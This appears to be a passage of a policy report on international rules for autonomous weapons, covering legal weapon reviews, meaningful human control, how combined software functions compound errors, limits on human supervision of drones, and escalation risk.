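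On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The decision does not restrict any weapon yet. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The convention under which they are negotiating works by consensus, so either country could block a treaty there.

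### Article 36 reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already imposes a binding duty on states to review new weapons of every kind. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous weapon, reviewers would ask, for example, whether it can distinguish military targets from civilians where the state expects to use it. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's directive also requires a legal review.

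In practice these reviews usually examine a weapon before a state fields it, but the text also covers any "method of warfare", meaning a way of fighting. A state could therefore review the practice of letting a server assign targets to armed drones, even if it had already approved every drone. The article does not limit reviews to objects that a government buys as a single item.

It is hard to decide what to review and when. A recognition program that performs well against tanks in a desert may be unlawful to use in a town where it confuses tanks with lorries. New training data can also change its performance. A careful state would therefore specify the surroundings in which its approval is valid and repeat the review after a significant software change. It would also have to notice when soldiers in the field connect two approved systems to create a capability that no lawyer has reviewed.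 Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders can seldom check whether states do any of this.

### The Red Cross's critical functions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, treats a weapon as autonomous if it has autonomy in its "critical functions", which are selecting and attacking targets. Autonomous navigation or take-off does not count. This definition keeps the debate on the decision to use force, and a government can apply it without deciding whether a whole machine is intelligent or autonomous. Most Ukrainian drone modules would fall outside this definition because the pilot selects the target, no matter how much of the flight the software controls.

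The test can draw attention away from functions that are not critical in this sense but still affect who gets hurt. For example, a navigation error may bring a weapon to the wrong street, where its selection function correctly recognises a vehicle of the permitted type. The weapon then harms people it was not meant to attack.

The ICRC's recommendations partly make up for this. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, it called for bans on weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and on weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, the area and duration of operation, and the scale of use. It also called for human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. The limits on area and duration concern the mission more than the weapon itself. The same Harpy would raise far less concern on a ten-minute flight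 over open sea than during nine hours above a city, but inspectors could not see that difference by examining the weapon alone.

### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and governments want a treaty to require "meaningful human control", a phrase popularised from 2013 by the British campaign group Article 36. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude token involvement, such as a person pressing a button whenever a light comes on.

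The moral argument for the requirement is that a person should make the decision to kill, because a person can understand what it means. Gillibrand told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". The legal argument is that commanders must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and both can change while a weapon is searching. A person who approved an attack on a truck depot at dawn may not know that refugees arrived there at noon. Supporters also hope that human control will make responsibility easier to assign, because someone will have known about the particular attack and been able to prevent it.

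Opponents object that nobody agrees on what the phrase means. A Just Security article describes it as no less ambiguous than the American standard of appropriate judgment. A strict version could forbid useful defences, since no crew can deliberate over each of 20 incoming missiles. It could also put a country that obeyed it at a disadvantage against one that did not, particularly where jamming prevents operators from controlling their weapons. Human involvement also does not guarantee better decisions. A Patriot crew controlled the launch that destroyed the Tornado, and the crew of the *Vincennes* made its mistake although the ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner's climb and civilian transponder code.

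The vagueness is a serious problem but not a decisive one. Law relies on many general terms, such as "reasonable" and "proportionate", and courts and armies work out what they mean over time. The objection about military disadvantage is stronger for Ukraine than for a country that is not under attack, and it applies to almost any restriction on weapons. The Patriot cases are probably the best argument against a simple requirement for human approval. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed a source of information other than the system it was supervising, and training that gave it a reason to wait, which suggests that a better requirement would include both.

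A requirement of that kind would have to apply to the mission. Whether control is meaningful depends on how long ago a person made the decision, what the person knew, how much could have changed since and whether anyone can still stop the attack. Two brigades could use identical drones and differ on all of these points. Negotiators could set limits for each, such as a maximum time between a person's last look at the target area and the strike. Such limits would be harder to agree on than a phrase, and much harder to verify from outside, because an inspector who examined the drones would find no evidence of them.

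## How combining functions changes error and oversight

An inspector who examines one drone at a time will also miss the errors that arise when functions work together. One function's mistake becomes the next one's input, and the person who might have caught it may have made the last human decision minutes or hours earlier. The cases differ in when that decision came and what anyone could do about a mistake.

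| Case | Functions combined | Last human decision | Chance to intervene | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent, first run (1999) | Planning, execution, fault diagnosis | Setting the goals and starting the run | Commands from Earth while the probe was in contact, including one to shut the program down | Two processes waited for each other, and the engine kept firing |
| Patriot and the Tornado (2003) | Detection, tracking, classification, threat ranking, missile guidance | Firing on a track that the computer had classified as a missile | About a minute in which to hold fire | Over-broad classification criteria, the aircraft's transponder and several cross-checks |
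| Patriot and the F/A-18 (2003) | The same functions, with automatic launch | An order to launch or, in Hawley's account, only to make launchers ready | Aborting the interceptors in flight | A mistaken or false track, which a second battery seemed to confirm |
| Ukrainian FPV drones with modules | Tracking and terminal guidance, sometimes navigation and recognition | Marking the target on the screen | Steering or calling off the drone while the link lasts | In one test of a related drone, rain blurred the camera used for both navigation and recognition |
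| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia (2026), on the Ukrainian account | Navigation, recognition, target selection, terminal guidance | Choosing the petrol station and launching | None, because the drone had no antenna | The drone hit a building; nobody has established which function failed |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft (2026 prototypes) | Flight control, route planning, sensor use, coordination | Assigning a task; the Air Force has not published which actions need approval | New orders over the data link | One prototype's autopilot miscalculated its weight and centre of gravity |

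Only the combat aircraft's crash clearly came from a single faulty function. The time available to intervene ranged from hours to none. There was some time in both Patriot shootings, but the aircraft were still shot down.

### Small failure rates in a long chain

A hypothetical drone mission needs five functions, each of which works on 95% of missions. If the failures are independent, meaning that one function's failure doesn't change the chance of another's, all five work on about 77% of missions (0.95⁵). For all five to work on 95% of missions, each would have to work on about 99%.

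Failures of functions in one machine are rarely independent. A drone that needs five functions, each of which works on 95% of missions, would succeed on 95% of missions if the functions always failed together, but on only 75% if no two ever failed on the same mission. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise 95% reliability for every function and sell a drone that fails on a quarter of its missions.

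This calculation treats all failures alike, although a drone that gets lost and lands in a field does much less damage than one that attacks the wrong vehicle. It also leaves out that one function can sometimes make up for a fault elsewhere, as when Remote Agent made a new plan to work around a camera that appeared to be stuck on.

### When one fault defeats two checks

When functions fail from a shared cause, a mission can be more likely to succeed but less safe. If the mission needs every function, failures that coincide spoil fewer missions than the same number of failures spread across different missions. But if one function is supposed to catch another's errors, the designer needs them to fail at different times.

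Suppose, again for illustration, that two programs check each target before a drone attacks, and each misses 5% of errors. If the programs fail independently, both miss 0.25% of errors (0.05 × 0.05). Now suppose both rely on one camera that fails 2% of the time, and both programs miss every error when it fails, which is called a common-cause failure. They then both miss about 2.2% of errors (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025), nine times as many as before.

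Improving the programs would barely help, since even if each missed only 1% of errors while the camera worked, the joint rate would still be about 2%. With the original programs, giving the second its own camera, with a separate 2% chance of failing, would cut the joint rate to about 0.5%. The extra camera would add weight and cost, and fog could still obscure the view of both.

A human check can share a cause with the machine as well, as the Patriot crew's did in the Tornado shooting.

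The problem grows when many weapons run the same software. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, treats this as a central danger of autonomous weapons. According to Gizmodo, Scharre warned that a faulty weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and that others of its type might do the same at the same time. Suppose each of 100 drones has an independent 1% chance of misreading targets on a given day. On average, one drone will do so each day. If the drones instead share a flaw that causes this error on one day in 100, the long-run average is the same, but all 100 drones fail on the same day.

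### Wider searches

Recognition software can become more dangerous at the same accuracy if a drone flies further and examines more objects. Suppose, again for illustration, that the software has a 0.5% chance of wrongly attacking each civilian vehicle it examines. The chance that it attacks none of *n* vehicles is 0.995ⁿ, so the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 63% over 200 vehicles and about 87% over 400.

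Doubling the radius of a search quadruples its area. If vehicles are spread evenly, drones that would have examined 50 of them now examine 200, and the chance of a wrongful attack rises from 22% to 63%. A bigger battery or a better navigation program could extend the radius this way, but a tester who checked only the recognition software would find no change.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the software misidentifies only one model of van, the chance of at least one wrongful attack depends mostly on whether such vans are in the area. If they are, several may be hit. A wider search also finds more legitimate targets, which is why armed forces want it.

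### Recognition in unfamiliar places

A search that covers more ground may also take the software into places it was not trained for, where its error rate is unlikely to stay at 0.5%. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a neural network to distinguish 40 models of civilian vehicle in radar images. The network was right 96.8% of the time on fresh images from the scenes used in training, but 22.8% of the time in new scenes. Random guessing would have been right 2.5% of the time.

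The background caused a small part of the drop. When Shaya trained a network on images with the vehicles blanked out, it still correctly identified the vehicle model from the surroundings in 75.6% of the training-scene images. In new scenes the surroundings were misleading, and networks that saw only the vehicle did better, at 30.8%. But those networks had scored 94.7% in the training scenes, so most of the drop remained without the background. A model already trained on about 180,000 radar images reached only 16.8% in the new scenes. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the images, had already reported that methods that did well on older collections could not cope with changes of scene and angle.

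The viewing angle matters particularly when functions are combined. A network that Shaya trained on images taken from 30 degrees below the horizontal was about 88% accurate at that angle, 71% at 45 degrees and 30% at 60 degrees. In an autonomous aircraft, the route-planning software would largely determine the angle. If it chose a steeper approach to avoid air defences, it could make the recognition software much less accurate even though both programs were working as designed.

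Filling only some of the gaps in the training images can lower accuracy for the vehicles whose gaps remain. For vehicles with no images within 45 degrees of the test angle, accuracy was 22.4% when no other vehicle had images from that angle either. It fell to 9.0% when most of the others did, because the network mistook most images of the vehicles without that angle for vehicles it had seen from it. A weapon might similarly label an ambulance missing from its training images as the military truck it most resembles.

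Telling 40 civilian models apart is much harder than telling a tank from a car, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem for a weapon with a few broad categories. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on the easier task of finding people and vehicles in military footage from France and Norway. The best detector approached 30% average precision, which is not the share of objects found but a score that penalises missed objects, false alarms and badly placed outlines. The models were off the shelf and had not been trained on military images. They included YOLOv5, which Russia's V2U reportedly uses, though Russia may have trained its version on better data. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial.

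Training a detector on more images of a difficult setting may not make it reliable there. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), scenes with buildings made up 43% of the training frames, but the detector still performed poorly in them, partly because it mistook aircraft for drones. An interceptor that acted on this mistake could attack a crewed aircraft.

Testing a weapon in only one environment can hide its weaknesses in others. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon that developers train on many landscapes but test only in temperate Europe. As they keep adjusting it to do well in those tests, it may get worse in the tropics, even though the original training covered them.

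### Too many combinations to test

Functions also affect each other through their modes. Suppose each of six functions has four modes, such as off, normal, degraded and recovering. They have 4⁶, or 4,096, joint states. Testing each state for an hour would take about 171 days without a break, and adding a seventh function would raise the number of states to 16,384.

Testers can reduce the work by covering every pair of functions instead of every joint state. Six functions form 15 pairs, each with 16 combinations of modes, for a total of 240 combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them because each test checks 15 combinations at once. This method would miss a fault that occurs only when three functions are in particular modes. It could also miss one like Remote Agent's deadlock, which depended on the order of steps within the functions' modes.

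The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems whose parts interact in complex ways with little slack between them. Scharre applies this theory to autonomous weapons. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviews 45 studies and similarly concludes that nobody can fully assure these weapons' reliability, because their subsystems interact unpredictably. More than half of the studies were position papers, so this conclusion reflects expert opinion more than measured failure rates.

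Other researchers note that the US Navy's aircraft carriers and submarines have excellent safety records despite their complex, interdependent technology. They attribute this to organisations that learn from failures and defer to expertise. *Machine Failing* argues that both schools pay too little attention to how armed forces buy and develop software. Remote Agent's deadlock supports this criticism, because NASA staff already had a tool that could probably have found it before the flight.

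### The time a person needs

A person can prevent a mistake only if

*time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit < time left before the irreversible act.*

A hypothetical drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 40 seconds to hit a target it locks onto from 1,000 metres away. If the operator needs 6 seconds to notice that the target is wrong and 5 to decide, and the drone takes another 3 to receive the command and respond, the operator can stop the attack in 14 seconds. A lock from 300 metres leaves only 12 seconds, so the operator can't stop the attack in time, even with the same abort button.

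Automation can slow decisions as well as speed them up. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a review of about four decades of experience, found that decision aids made decisions take longer, often without making them as accurate as designers had hoped.

Supervising several machines adds delays. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide the time a person spends on each robot into choosing which one needs attention, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and entering the command. With one robot, the first two steps take almost no time.

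When the total time an operator needs to intervene exceeds the time left, the power to override is only nominal. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an override, from indirect control, which rests on justified trust in the system's performance. Once direct control is too slow, people have only indirect control, so the quality of the tests behind that trust matters more than the ability to abort.

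### How many machines one person can supervise

The limit on machines per operator, or fan-out, follows from two quantities. Interaction time (*I*) is how long a person must attend to a machine before it can continue alone. Neglect time (*N*) is how long it then performs acceptably without attention. Each machine therefore takes up *I* out of every *N* + *I* seconds of the operator's time. With *m* machines, the operator is busy for a fraction *m* × *I* / (*N* + *I*) of the time. This cannot exceed 1, so

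*m* ≤ (*N* + *I*) / *I*.

Olsen and Goodrich proposed this formula in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. For example, if a drone needs 30 seconds of attention and then runs alone for 150, the limit is (30 + 150) / 30, or six drones.

In practice the limit is often lower, because machines have to wait their turn and the operator loses track of them. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added these delays to a simulation in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, and the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%. It fell by 36% even when the operator dealt only with exceptions. In the example, those reductions would leave two drones and about four, respectively.

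Published limits on how many robots one person can control vary widely. US civil rules allow a pilot to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), while *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which an operator could command eight to twelve robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person commanded 100 ground robots and drones in an exercise at a US Army training site. The commander gave whole groups orders, such as to survey a building, and software chose which robots would carry them out. Because each order covered many robots, the commander spent much less time interacting with each one.

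The exercise shows that there is no fixed limit of about ten robots per person, but it is weak evidence that one person could check 100 weapons. Printed tags that the robots' cameras could easily read stood in for enemies and civilians, so the commander did not have to catch difficult recognition errors. Adams and colleagues classified the commanders as overloaded in only 3.2% of 12,181 workload estimates, but that low rate does not help if the overload comes just when a robot is about to make a mistake.

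Sudden changes in the number of drones can also affect operators' accuracy. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, asked volunteers to watch short clips of simulated drones and report the colour of the one that vanished. Jumps of eight or more drones between clips lowered their accuracy, while changes of two or four had little effect. A pilot who takes over another pilot's aircraft mid-mission could face a similar jump, though trained crews might cope better than online volunteers.

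The formula has a more basic problem for weapons, because neglect time lasts as long as the machine seems to perform well. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot can move quickly towards its goal while heading into a dead end. Similarly, a drone closing on the wrong vehicle seems to be performing perfectly. For oversight, neglect time should end early enough for the operator to stop a mistake before it becomes irreversible.

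The formula also assumes that demands are spread evenly over time. Suppose two of the six drones lock on to targets at the same moment, each 40 seconds from impact. The operator spends 30 seconds on the first and would finish with the second after 60, 20 seconds too late. If the drones must wait for approval, the second may lose its target. If they attack unless someone objects, the second attack goes ahead before the operator has finished checking it.

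### Five oversight gaps and possible remedies

The most obvious gap arises when a drone has no link to its operator. It could be programmed to abort whenever it loses contact, but an enemy could then stop every attack by jamming. Such a rule would remove much of the reported benefit of Ukraine's guidance modules, which keep working after jamming cuts the link. A narrower rule would let a drone finish an attack on a target that a person had chosen but forbid it to choose another. The Pentagon required something similar of semi-autonomous weapons until 2023. The narrower rule would keep most of the military benefit, but it would not protect a civilian who walks up to the target after the link fails.

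Even with a working link, a person may not have time to use it. An independent monitoring program that can stop the attack could react faster. It would need its own sensors to avoid failing from the same cause as the system it monitors. Its decision would also take time, and *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that developers should measure this time alongside accuracy. The monitor also cannot rely only on how confident the recognition software is. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that a common way of estimating accuracy from a detector's own output tends to be too optimistic when conditions change.

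False alarms are probably the monitor's main drawback. Suppose one attack in 1,000 is a mistake, and the monitor stops 90% of mistakes but also 5% of sound attacks. For every 1,000 attacks, it would stop an average of about 50 sound ones and 0.9 mistakes. That may be acceptable when the drones are cheap and the mistakes would kill civilians. It would be much harder to accept in a missile defence system, where stopping a sound engagement can also lead to deaths.

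Approval can also become outdated while a weapon searches, and a monitor that checks for unfamiliar images may not detect the change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a "concept shift", in which the inputs look the same but the correct label has changed. For example, a truck depot may look the same from above after refugees have taken shelter there.

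Limits on area and duration deal with this more directly. In the example of the scattered tanks, the swarm might have to search more than 300 square kilometres after 20 minutes but only about 20 after five, so a drone might examine far fewer civilian vehicles. However, under such limits crews may have to launch from closer to the enemy, and a Harpy could no longer circle for hours waiting for a radar to switch on.

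An alternative to a time limit is to tell machines the purpose of the mission as well as the target. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that people will increasingly command robots instead of controlling them, much as officers give subordinates an intent and let them choose the method. A good subordinate would notice if the purpose no longer applied. But Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several principles of this kind of command. For now, a time limit is more dependable because the drone needs only a clock to follow it.

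Reviewing each part of a mission separately leaves a gap, because two approved systems may behave badly together. The natural remedy is to test the whole mission in realistic surroundings with every program connected, but proving reliability this way is expensive. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of missions fail, testers would need about 300 trials in a row without a failure. Doing this for all 12 possible pairings of combat aircraft and mission software would take about 3,600 flights, and a significant update could mean starting again. Most of the trials can be simulated, but only for conditions that someone has modelled. A smaller set of real trials is still worthwhile because it can reveal faults in the connections between programs, even if it cannot establish a failure rate.

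Finally, if nobody can find out why a mission went wrong, the same mistake may happen again. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) argues that the debate over who is responsible for a machine's attack leaves out many accidents that nobody anticipated. A useful log would record the camera frames and labels from around the time the weapon selected a target, the commands between programs, the software versions and the state of the link. At an illustrative 2 megabytes a second, a 30-minute flight would need only 3.6 gigabytes, so storage is cheap. It is harder to protect the memory from the explosion and keep its contents secret. An enemy who recovers a readable log can learn how to fool the weapon, but encryption would also keep out independent investigators unless the state that used the weapon gave them the key.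 Logging is probably still the best value of these remedies, although it cannot prevent the first mistake.

### Could a mistake start a war?

Some researchers worry that such a mistake could spread beyond one mission. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous border patrol that misidentifies warning shots as an attack and returns fire. The other side cannot tell whether a commander ordered this, so it may assume one did and respond. If its weapons are also autonomous, several exchanges could take place before anyone in authority understands the first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this to a flash crash, in which a market collapses within minutes, except that the result is violence instead of lost money.

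Autonomous weapons could also lead to war more gradually. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that governments will start and escalate conflicts more readily if fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. Cools and Maathuis add that fast, precise weapons may give an advantage to whoever strikes first. A paper in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, likewise concludes that these systems make unintended escalation more likely.

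The best evidence on the other side comes from wargames that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran with senior military officers. No team proposed retaliatory strikes when an opponent shot down a drone, but every team chose to retaliate when the aircraft was crewed, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. Lin-Greenberg calls this "remote-controlled restraint" in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Similarly, no wider war followed when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019. The World's *Ladder Theory Part I* (2022) attributes this to the aircraft being a drone.

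This is a good reply to the claim that uncrewed weapons always make escalation more likely, but it only partly answers the worry about mistakes. The wargames tested how people react to losing a machine, whereas the border patrol in the example may have killed someone. The officers' readiness to retaliate for the loss of a crewed aircraft suggests that such a death could provoke retaliation too. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that Lin-Greenberg also finds that states use drones more readily in disputes. There may therefore be more incidents, even if each is less likely to escalate.

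Another reply is that governments can usually take longer to respond than their weapons do. A drone may attack within seconds, but moving troops takes days, and leaders can wait for an explanation. People have also made terrible mistakes without starting a full-scale war, as when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A war fought entirely at machine speed therefore seems unlikely over most borders. This is less reassuring where both sides keep automatic weapons close together, or where a government believes it would lose its forces if it waited.

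A mistake may be more dangerous if the state that made it cannot prove it was a mistake. Britain and the United States shared evidence after the Tornado was shot down because they were allies. A rival would have less reason to accept an apology. The state could make its apology more believable by releasing a log that shows the software misread the target, but to convince its rival, it might also have to reveal how the weapon chooses targets.
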